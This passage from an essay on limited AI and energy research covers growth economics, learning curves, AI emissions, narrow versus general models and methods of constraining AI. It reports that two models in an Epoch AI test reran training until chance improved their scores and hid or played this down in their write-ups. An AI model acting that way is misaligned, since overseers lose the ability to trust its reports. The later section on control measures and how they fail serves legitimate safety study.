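The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that some tasks, which he calls "weak links", hold back the whole economy. His standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 by a stiffened rubber seal and would not have been saved by better engines. He also uses the example of a desktop computer, which now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. Its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because she still has to decide what to calculate.

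Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much this matters. They suppose that part of the economy becomes infinitely productive while the rest stays as it is:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *s* is the share of the economy that becomes infinitely productive, and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti normally set *σ* at 0.3, which means that more of one task does not easily make up for less of another. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for half of all paid labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by a little under a fifth.

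The formula also helps quantify Suleyman's point that energy affects the cost of everything. If energy takes 6% of all spending and becomes free, output rises by about 2.7%. That would be worth trillions of dollars a year worldwide, but it would not transform the economy. The real gain could be larger, because the calculation leaves out activities that hardly exist today because energy costs too much, such as desalinating seawater to irrigate deserts.

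These results depend heavily on *σ*. If it were 0.75 instead of 0.3, automating that third of the economy would more than triple output. Jones and Tonetti also used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks machines have taken over since 1950, which they call "heroic measurement".

They then simulate future growth. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060. But in their model, this can happen only when machines take over the last few tasks. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95% would make output only about 3.6 times as large.

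### Could robots clear the later bottlenecks?

Many people who expect much faster growth accept this arithmetic but think AI will take over the remaining tasks sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, mainly because its author expects earlier automation.

Their argument applies to the ten years after discovery. Engineers design the pilot plant, welders and electricians build it, and lawyers prepare the permits. If AI supplied cheap experts and robots supplied cheap manual labour, all of this work could speed up together, with no slow two thirds to limit the gain. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, think the effect could begin before there are many robots, because AI directing human workers could raise physical output tenfold within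 a few years. They argue that robot factories would then build more robot factories.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast such an economy could grow. It starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. It assumes that machines do all the work and calculates the fastest rate at which factories and equipment can reproduce themselves. For example, if $3 billion of equipment can produce $2 billion of additional equipment a year after replacing whatever wears out, the stock grows by two thirds annually and doubles in about 16 months. The article estimates that physical output in the real economy could double roughly every year, even with today's manufacturing methods.

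A sequel, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics*, explains why this could not begin at once. The American economy produces too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, for maximum growth. It would first have to expand the industries that make equipment for other industries.

An economy like that could greatly shorten scale-up and construction. Demonstration would be harder to shorten, because running a hundred test plants for a month doesn't show how one plant will wear after five years. AI can help a little by predicting wear from early data. In 2019, researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute used data from a lithium-ion cell's first 100 charges to predict how many charges it would last, with an error of about 9%. But they had trained their model on cells of the same chemistry, and a new chemistry might fail in ways no earlier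 cell had.

The AI industry's own building programme suggests that there are limits to what money alone can achieve. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Five of them together now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Yet they still face slow grid connections, scarce gas turbines and a shortage of memory chips that the IEA expects to last at least until the end of 2027. Some American developers are building their own gas power stations instead, but to keep the supply reliable they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their data centres use. Robots might eventually relieve these shortages, though at first they would compete for some of the same chips and electrical parts.

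Most versions of the limited-AI strategy cannot count on an industrial explosion. Doubling industry every year would require something close to AGI, which Aguirre and Suleyman want to avoid. Plan A would allow such growth, within its cap on robot production. Under the stricter proposals, AI could still advise the people who design and build power plants, but those people would still limit the pace.

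### Learning curves

For solar power and batteries, the wait for a discovery may not be the main problem. Both have become cheaper largely as manufacturers made more of them. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this relationship a learning curve. Solar panels have followed one for decades, with the price falling by roughly 20% for each doubling of cumulative production:

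cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × 0.8^*n*

After ten doublings, when manufacturers have made about a thousand times as many panels, a panel costs about 11% of its original price. Battery cell prices have fallen in a similar way.

Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling makes panels 20% cheaper. An AI-designed material that also made panels 20% cheaper would then give a one-time gain of three years. If AI instead helped developers find sites and connect projects faster, so that cumulative production doubled every two years, there would be six doublings in twelve years instead of four. Panels would then be 36% cheaper than on the slower path, without any new material.

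A new material also has to catch up with the old one on price. A new battery chemistry might start at twice the price of the existing one, with both prices falling by the same percentage each time total production doubles. The new chemistry's total production is tiny, so it might double every year while the older one's doubles every three. Matching the older battery's price would still take almost five years, and somebody would have to buy the expensive batteries in the meantime. AI would help more by finding a chemistry that existing factories can make, since that chemistry could start much further down the learning curve.

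Research and cheaper raw materials also lower costs, and falling prices are one reason production grows, so learning curves don't prove that production alone lowers costs. Not all technologies follow these curves. Nuclear plants in the United States became more expensive as the industry built more of them. Solar panels and battery cells are small, nearly identical and made by the million, so manufacturers get far more chances to improve them. A fusion plant would be more like a nuclear plant in this respect.

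Renewable power is currently expanding with existing technology. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* gives the International Energy Agency's forecast that renewable generation will grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year through 2030, with solar providing more than 60% of the increase. Solar alone would add more electricity each year than all the world's data centres used in 2025.

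The rest of the energy system still needs new technology. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. These technologies already exist and need help with the later stages, so a faster search for crystals would do little for them.

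### Estimates of emissions and energy savings

Stern and colleagues estimate that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, compared with a path based on governments' announced climate pledges. They considered three sectors that together produce nearly half of global emissions. They rated each product's cost, appeal and availability with and without AI, then converted the ratings into market shares using the S-shaped curves that similar products had followed.

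| Source of savings | Billion tonnes a year by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Better management of solar and wind power | 1.8 |
| Substitutes for meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 |
| Shared vehicles and more electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |

In the high estimate, more than half of the savings come from food. Most of the savings in power and transport come from using equipment better. Stern and colleagues expect AI to have almost no effect on how quickly people adopt solar and wind, because both are already cheap and attractive. Electric cars' larger market share saves only 0.2 billion tonnes, which includes the effects of better charger placement and of cheaper batteries that AI helps to discover. Better battery materials would therefore provide at most about 6% of the total, though 2035 may be too early for materials discovered now to have much effect.

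The figure of 1.8 billion tonnes rests on the generous assumption that AI would raise the electricity that solar and wind equipment delivers by up to 20%. Better forecasts and grid control can reduce wasted power, but weather determines most of what a panel produces. The savings from shared vehicles are also uncertain, since cheap driverless taxis could lead people to travel further. Several of the researchers work for Systemiq, a consultancy, which has not published the underlying data. An earlier estimate by Microsoft and PwC put the possible cut in global emissions by 2030 at 1.5% to 4%, and another by Google and BCG put it at 5% to 10%, but both involved companies that sell AI.

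The IEA's 2026 update is more cautious. It estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use. The estimate assumes that energy companies overcome the barriers to using AI. The companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest barrier, and many have scattered data or equipment that isn't connected to a network. The estimate covers only known uses, such as running factories more efficiently, so any savings from an unexpected discovery would be additional.

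### AI's own electricity and the rebound effect

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's total. Consumption by AI-focused centres grew by 50% in 2025. The 2030 forecast equals 3.4 exajoules, so if AI saved the full 13 exajoules, it would save several times as much energy as all data centres use. The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. Stern and colleagues allow for 400 million to 1.6 billion tonnes, partly because they assume that electricity gets no cleaner after 2022. Both estimates are well below the savings that Stern and colleagues project, but the data centres are already running and most of the savings have yet to happen.

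Efficiency alone won't keep AI's energy consumption down. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. But generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Switching from a text answer to an agent that uses a thousand times the energy cancels three years of tenfold annual improvement.

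Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, used a model of the American energy system to study how efficiency gains and growing demand affect AI's electricity use. They multiplied the amount of computing people want by the energy each computation needs. With no further gains in efficiency, AI data centres would use about 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of American electricity. The result hardly changed when they varied how strongly customers respond to prices, which suggests that a modest tax on electricity would do little to restrain consumption, at least in the United States. When they assumed that demand for AI rises faster as people get richer, consumption in mid-century was about 150% higher.

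Savings elsewhere can also shrink through the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because efficiency has made it cheaper. If AI cuts the energy needed per kilometre of driving by 20% and people then drive 10% further, energy use falls by only 12%. If they drive 25% further, the saving disappears. Stern and colleagues leave rebound out of their estimate. They point out that it could raise or lower emissions, since cheaper energy might also make carbon capture affordable.

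The IEA estimates that if AI makes the economy grow faster, world energy demand in 2035 could be 1% to 4% higher than otherwise. That is close to the 3% that AI might save, so AI could raise or lower total consumption, although the two percentages use different measures of energy. Higher consumption need not raise emissions if the additional energy is clean, and the agency finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than any growth from AI does.

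## Does the research need general intelligence?

Much of the AI now used in energy fits Aguirre's view that nuclear physicists need better tools, not an artificial colleague. The networks that help shape the plasma in MAST Upgrade do only that, and the surrogate models that filter crystal structures only estimate energies. But Elements Claw also relied on a language model, which is a general system. The dispute is over how much of the research needs that generality, and whether any of it needs AGI.

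### Why specialised systems might be enough

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre points out that some of the most capable AI systems, including ones that make scientific predictions or play games, are much narrower than general language models and need less computing power. He would also allow general systems, as long as they stay at human level. He sees no need for "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses" when AI could bring out the abilities of millions of living people.

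The case for limited AI assumes that people can keep up with their tools. If a fusion team spends half its time on calculations and half on deciding what to try and interpreting the results, Amdahl's law means that even instant calculations could at most double its output. An AI that could also do the physicists' other work could speed up the second half as well.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) make a more technical proposal, which is to build many small language models, each superhuman in one field. They call this domain-specific superintelligence. They argue that today's models reason deeply only in areas like mathematics and programming, which have precise definitions and rules, and that engineers should build a similar structure for other fields.

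The engineers would start by turning a field's knowledge into a graph of facts and relationships. A battery graph might record that one solvent breaks down above 4.3 volts and that one cathode charges to 4.5 volts. Software would combine these facts into exercises, such as whether that solvent can be paired with that cathode, and a small model would learn by solving thousands of them. Another model would split each user's question into parts and send them to the small models trained in the relevant fields. Belova and colleagues are partly trying to save electricity, since small models use much less of it and some could run on a phone.

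For energy research, the graph is also the weak point, because it contains what chemists already know and lacks the facts they hope to discover. A model trained this way might be very good at combining known facts and still be unable to tell whether an untested compound conducts ions. It would need experiments or a surrogate model trained on simulations to find out.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and argue that even human intelligence isn't general. They say people believe their intelligence is general because they cannot see their blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program. The group, which includes the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, would judge an AI by how quickly it learns new and important tasks. They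 expect a specialist AI, which concentrates its computing power on a few tasks, to beat one that spreads the same power over many.

They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no learning method beats every other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. But in most possible problems, earlier examples give no hint about later ones. Real problems have a lot in common, so what a model learns from physics can help it with chemistry, and practice at programming helps it simulate both. Breadth therefore has benefits as well as drawbacks, and only experiments can show which are larger for a given task.

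### What physics leaves to be found

Physics limits how much any intelligence could improve some energy technologies. The best ordinary solar panels turn about a quarter of the sunlight that hits them into electricity, and a cell with a single light-absorbing layer cannot exceed about 34%. Even a superintelligence could get only about a third more power from that design. Making a kilogram of hydrogen from water takes at least 39 kilowatt-hours of energy, and existing equipment uses roughly 50 to 55, so a perfect machine would save about a quarter. Where so little improvement is left, good engineers with a specialised program could probably find most of it.

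Other technologies are far from their physical limits. The chemical reaction in a lithium-air battery could in theory store more than ten times as much energy per kilogram as today's lithium-ion cells, and no known physical law rules out a superconductor that works at room temperature. Stacking many layers in a solar cell raises its efficiency limit to about 69% in ordinary sunlight. Limits on efficiency also don't stop solar panels from getting cheaper as manufacturers produce more of them.

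The argument from physics is therefore strong for electrolysers and ordinary solar panels, and weak for superconductors. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho recommend making such arguments through exploratory engineering, in which forecasters study what could be built and state exactly what abilities they assume the AI has. They object that forecasts of futuristic technology often rely only on AI becoming more capable, without seriously analysing how hard the technology is to build.

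### Why generality might matter

Choosing a research problem takes knowledge of many fields. A company deciding whether to spend ten years on sodium batteries has to consider the chemistry, the price of lithium, what existing factories can make, fire regulations and how much weight car buyers will tolerate. A model that predicts voltages helps with only a small part of this decision. If Yaghi is right that choosing has become the bottleneck in materials research, better narrow models will produce more candidates without helping much with the choice.

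This doesn't prove that the research needs AGI. An AI that only matched people would be no better at choosing than a good laboratory director, although it could study many more options. To choose much better than the best directors, an AI would need broad judgement well above human level, which would make it close to the kind of system the limited-AI strategy is meant to avoid.

General models also improve quickly. The leading score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the skills that AI research requires. A laboratory that builds its tools around a general model can switch to a better one every few months,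 whereas Belova and colleagues' specialist models would each need new training.

These models have improved quickly, but they still don't match an employee across a range of work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

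### Do tools become agents?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives another reason to expect limited systems to fall behind. A tool has to wait for a person to approve each step, so an agent can do the same work faster. Agents should also learn better, because they can choose which examples to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a hard case. Branwen concludes that agents would beat tools even at tasks that seem to need only prediction.

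An AI can find an answer in far fewer tests if it chooses each one after seeing the last result. Suppose a coating fails at some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 °C, and engineers want to find it to the nearest degree. A program can halve the range with each test and finish in ten, whereas engineers who fix the whole plan in advance need about a thousand.

A tool in Karnofsky's sense could still do this. It would display each temperature to try, and a person would run the furnace and report back. The gain in learning comes from the AI choosing the experiments. Having it run them too would only save time, and how much depends on the work. If a furnace run lasts a day, a chemist who spends ten minutes reviewing each one slows the research by less than 1%, but plasma control leaves no time for review.

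### MAI-DxO runs on general models

MAI-DxO, Suleyman's main example of an AI for a single field, uses general language models to play a panel of doctors with different roles, who question the patient, weigh the cost of each test and debate the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduced the system, attributes its success to "thoughtful orchestration of today's best off-the-shelf models", and Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* says the design can work with any of them.

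Microsoft published results for its diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, in *Science* in October 2026. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as Park (2026) reported in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Doctors got 22% right without reference materials and 36% when they could use textbooks and the internet. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

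The doctors were generalists, although hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or teams. Sizov (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that no specialists or teams took part. Microsoft has therefore not shown that MAI-DxO is above-expert AI. The cases were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study in a real hospital.

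The study also gives some idea of how much the specialised part contributes. Microsoft tried the system with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Sizov, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and Microsoft's orchestration added to it. Suleyman, by contrast, had expected models to become commodities and most of the value to come from the orchestration, in an interview described by Kantrowitz (2025) in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*. The new results suggest both matter, though Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that orchestration helped only a little in the emergency cases.

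MAI-DxO therefore supports the case for specialised products better than the case for specialised models. An energy company could copy the design and have simulated chemists, engineers and accountants debate which battery to build. But only its instructions and the software around it would limit the system to batteries.

### Can AI judge which experiments to run?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI models can choose experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight new tasks in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate AI coder, the same one every time, carried it out. The 24 human experts worked with the same coder, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt became the standard. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one high-end processor. The main measure was

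compute multiplier = processor time the expert needed / processor time the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match in about 17 hours what the best expert did in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

Since December 2025 the best multiplier has doubled about every three months, while the quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months. Models are mostly reaching a good answer sooner, which would help a laboratory with scarce equipment. But Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, whereas the best human researchers measured this variation first and ignored any gain smaller than it.

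TasteVal didn't test how well models choose problems, and it found no inventions. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Most tuned or combined known methods, and some changed one part of a method, but none had a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so 40 hours of experiments may be too little time for anyone to invent much.

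*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a much larger budget. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 processor-hours to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the researchers' paper. After Epoch AI adjusted for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score, and they hid or played this down in their write-ups.

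Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still fell short. Fable 5.1 tried the published method and abandoned it after several failed experiments. The same model had a multiplier of about 1.7 on TasteVal, probably better than the best human expert, though the margin of error was wide.

These results are compatible because the tests involve different kinds of work. A model can do well on TasteVal by steadily improving a score with ingredients it already knows, but Epoch AI's test required a new idea and the persistence to make it work. Energy research needs both kinds of work, since adjusting a battery additive is more like TasteVal and finding a new family of superconductors is more like inventing the training method. Epoch AI used only one invention, though, so another might have been easier or harder for the models to match.

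AI's choice of problems is harder to assess. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six language models from papers available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in specific approaches. This comparison measures resemblance to published work, and a proposal nobody pursued might still have been good. Human judgement isn't a firm standard either. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between proposals, and estimates that other researchers agree with those preferences only 77% of the time.

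TasteVal also bears on Gwern's argument. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 4.8 working through the separate coder with the same model writing and running the code itself. Its multiplier was 0.84 with the coder and 0.80 without, too close to tell apart. Separating planning from execution didn't measurably reduce how efficiently the model used experiments, although it nearly doubled the bill. The planner still chose every experiment, so this supports the idea that an AI can give up the power to run experiments with little harm to the research. It doesn't show what would happen if the AI also left the choice of experiments to people.

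### Why mathematics is easier to automate

AI has recently invented a great deal in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October 2026 an unreleased Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers to solve. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that the model had no human input. OpenAI refuted the same hypothesis with a proof that a program had checked line by line. Belova and colleagues recount that only two years earlier, Google DeepMind had used systems built for mathematics to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

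These results make it hard to argue that AI cannot produce new ideas, or that only specialised models can do expert work. They are weaker evidence about what AI can do in laboratory research. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and almost perfectly, so an AI can make many bad attempts and keep any that work. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. At the A-Lab's pace, 500 attempts to make a compound would take almost five months.

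Laboratory tests also give wrong results. Suppose 5 of the 500 candidates are good, and all of these pass a test, but so do 5% of the bad ones. About 30 candidates will pass, and 25 of them will be bad. Generating more candidates doesn't improve this ratio. Researchers have to repeat the tests or use better ones, as the A-Lab's team had to when it rechecked its X-ray patterns by hand.

In mathematics the goal is also exact, while a battery researcher often has to invent a substitute for the real goal, such as using 100 charges to predict a battery's life over fifteen years. When Jaffe and Sherburn tested something similar by hiding the scoring method in four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the fall could be due to chance. The human experts in the comparison could also see their scores, so the models may do better against experts who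 cannot.

Better predictions could reduce the number of experiments needed. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier results in each run. The best models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the last score will repeat and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap by late 2030. Better predictions would help most in research that varies a known recipe, because a new kind of compound has no earlier results of its own. An AGI would also have to test such a compound.

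### Which energy tasks suit which systems

| Task | Best choice at present | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating crystal energies or power flows | Narrow model | The inputs are fixed, simulations supply the data, and a slower program can check the answers |
| Keeping a plasma in shape | Narrow model | The controller has only milliseconds to respond |
| Sorting recyclables | Narrow model | The same judgement comes up thousands of times a day |
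| Reading papers and setting up simulations | General model under limits | The work draws on several fields and changes with each project |
| Choosing the next test of a known kind of material | General model under limits, with narrow models to predict the results | The model can learn from each result, and a chemist has time to review its choice |
| Writing recipes for new compounds | Neither yet | Researchers rarely record failed attempts |
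| Inventing a new class of material | Neither yet | There is little earlier data, and tests are slow |
| Deciding which problem deserves ten years of work | Neither yet | Experts disagree, and the outcome comes too late to correct the model |

A general model can use narrow models as tools, and this combination looks better than either alone for much of materials research. The combination produced Elements Claw's superconductors. Planning a grid upgrade could work the same way, with a language model comparing options and preparing the paperwork while a surrogate model calculates the power flows. Neither use requires AGI, or an AI with the authority to order equipment or operate the grid.

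The tasks that neither kind of AI does well are the best argument for AGI, but not all of them would be easy for an AGI. It might choose long-term problems better than people do, but nobody has a good way to test that in advance. Only one of the 510 recipes that language models wrote for Material Discovery Bench looked plausible, and a more general model would lack the same records. Laboratories could begin to fill that gap now by publishing their failed attempts, which would help both narrow and general models.

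## How can an AI be kept within limits, and how do limits fail?

A surrogate model that estimates power flows is limited by its design, because it only turns numbers about a grid into other numbers. A general model that reads papers, sets up simulations and picks the next battery experiment is harder to limit, because its developers have to hold back abilities that it already has or could easily gain.

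### Training on science alone

Developers could start by limiting what the model learns. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. The main benefit would be that a model that has no information about what people believe, or when they check its work, would be much less able to trick them.

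An AI that designs batteries could do part of its job this way, since it doesn't need to know anything about chemists to predict a voltage. But much of what chemists know about batteries is in papers and patents that people wrote to persuade other people. Without those, the model would have to learn from structures, measurements and equations, which is roughly what surrogate models already do. The language model in Elements Claw had to search the literature, so it could not have been a STEM AI in the strict sense.

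Hubinger points out that a model that considers only scientific problems might build another model to help solve them, and the new model might consider things outside science. He also notes that STEM AI couldn't help with alignment research, which requires thinking about people and what they want. Bengio's group and Plan A both call for limited AI to do that research, so this restriction would rule out one of their main uses for it.

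A less drastic method is to remove only dangerous knowledge. Developers can filter it out of the training text, or train a finished model to forget it, which is called unlearning. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered out text about dangerous biology. Their models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects, and largely resisted relearning the missing material during 10,000 steps of further training. However, the models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search engine may soon find what was removed. Unlearning is usually weaker than filtering, because a little retraining often brings the knowledge back.

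Filtering is also harder in chemistry than in a subject the model doesn't need. A model that designs batteries should warn its users about mixtures that explode or give off poisonous gas, which requires knowledge of what makes them dangerous.

### Removing goals or limiting the search

Bengio and colleagues would remove the AI's goals, but they also list partial measures for AIs that remain agents. Developers can limit an agent's knowledge, the number of actions it can choose from, or how far ahead it plans. An agent that plans one experiment at a time would struggle to carry out a scheme that takes months. It would also pass over an experiment that yields little information today but makes a much better one possible next week.

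In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the quantilizer, a design that limits how hard an AI searches for the best action. She started from the premise that an AI that always takes the highest-scoring action will exploit any mistake in the score. For example, if the score for a battery recipe ignores fumes, the highest-scoring recipe might give off poisonous ones.

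A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the recipes that experienced chemists might try, weighted by how likely they are to try each one. The AI ranks these recipes by score, keeps the top fraction *q* and picks one of them at random, using the same weights. Discarding the rest makes each remaining recipe 1/*q* times as likely as before, so for every recipe

chance that the quantilizer picks it ≤ chance that the chemists pick it / *q*

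The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the AI imitated the chemists. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limits as 10 times for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01.

Suppose one in a million of the chemists' choices would cause a disaster that the score doesn't detect. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. People only have to trust the chemists' usual behaviour to rely on this limit, even if they don't know what the disaster is or how to describe it to the AI. MIRI notes that no other strategy does better while keeping this kind of guarantee.

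The guarantee covers a single choice, but a laboratory makes many. If each of the Liverpool robot's 688 experiments had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one would be almost 7%. Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions can have extremely good or bad results, as they might in a laboratory that handles explosives.

The guarantee also protects least when a discovery has to go beyond what people would try. Suppose the breakthrough is a recipe that chemists would choose only once in a million attempts. Even if the AI correctly gives it the highest score, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Engineers could make the AI pick it reliably by lowering *q* to one in a million. But because the method limits actions only by how unusual they are, the limit on the probability of an equally unusual disaster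 would also rise to 0.000001 / 0.000001 = 1, which is no protection.

Using a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 is roughly like collecting 100 suggestions from a laboratory's chemists and using the best. This suits a search for a better mixture of known electrolyte ingredients, but it isn't much use for finding a new family of superconductors. Taylor suggested requiring low impact only within a chosen domain. For example, a laboratory could search freely for crystal structures on a computer and apply the quantilizer only to the temperatures and quantities it uses in the furnace. How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, as a commenter on Forethought's newsletter noted.

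Hubinger describes another safeguard with the same drawback, which is to train an agent to stop whenever it meets a situation too different from its training. This makes sense for plasma control, where the network could hand over to the conventional controller. But in materials research, new compounds are supposed to differ from anything in the training data, so the agent would stop at the most interesting ones.

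### Capping training compute

Aguirre would cap the computing power used to train AI and the computing power used to run it. Officials can check a training cap without judging what a model can do, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast this happens in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores from 38 tests into a single capability scale and related it to training compute:

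capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability increases with additional computing power, and *b* measures how good the training methods are. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods gave an estimate of 0.168 for *k*. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so each year's improvement in methods had the same effect as multiplying computing power by about six (e^(0.297/0.168)).

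Suppose a regulator forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations and never changes the rule.

| Years after the cap starts | Operations that a run at the cap would have needed with the original methods | Cap needed to keep capability the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If better methods cut the computing power needed to train a given model sixfold each year, then after three years a company that obeys the cap can train a model that would once have taken 216 times the cap. On Ho and colleagues' scale, three years of better methods at fixed compute add about 0.9 units, or 0.3 a year, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year from methods and computing power together, so freezing compute would have slowed progress by a little under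 half.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found a range from 1 to 50 times a year, depending mainly on which family of models they used to estimate *k*. Over three years, that could mean anything from no change to a factor of 125,000. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures something slightly different, the least compute that any model has needed to match an existing level of capability, and finds that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. A cap might therefore delay the first model at some level, but do much less to stop others from matching it later.

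Some better methods work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A low cap would prevent developers from fully benefiting from such methods, so the factor of 216 may be too high for a strict cap.

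Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models anywhere, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a cap at that level would have allowed them. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because researchers use it to find better methods. A cap on individual training runs does not restrict that use.

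His colleague Sam McCandlish drew the same lesson for regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic once supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for deciding which models a law should cover, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. He expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers. At a sixfold gain a year, though, better methods would offset the tenfold reduction in about 15 months. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

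### Measuring capability directly

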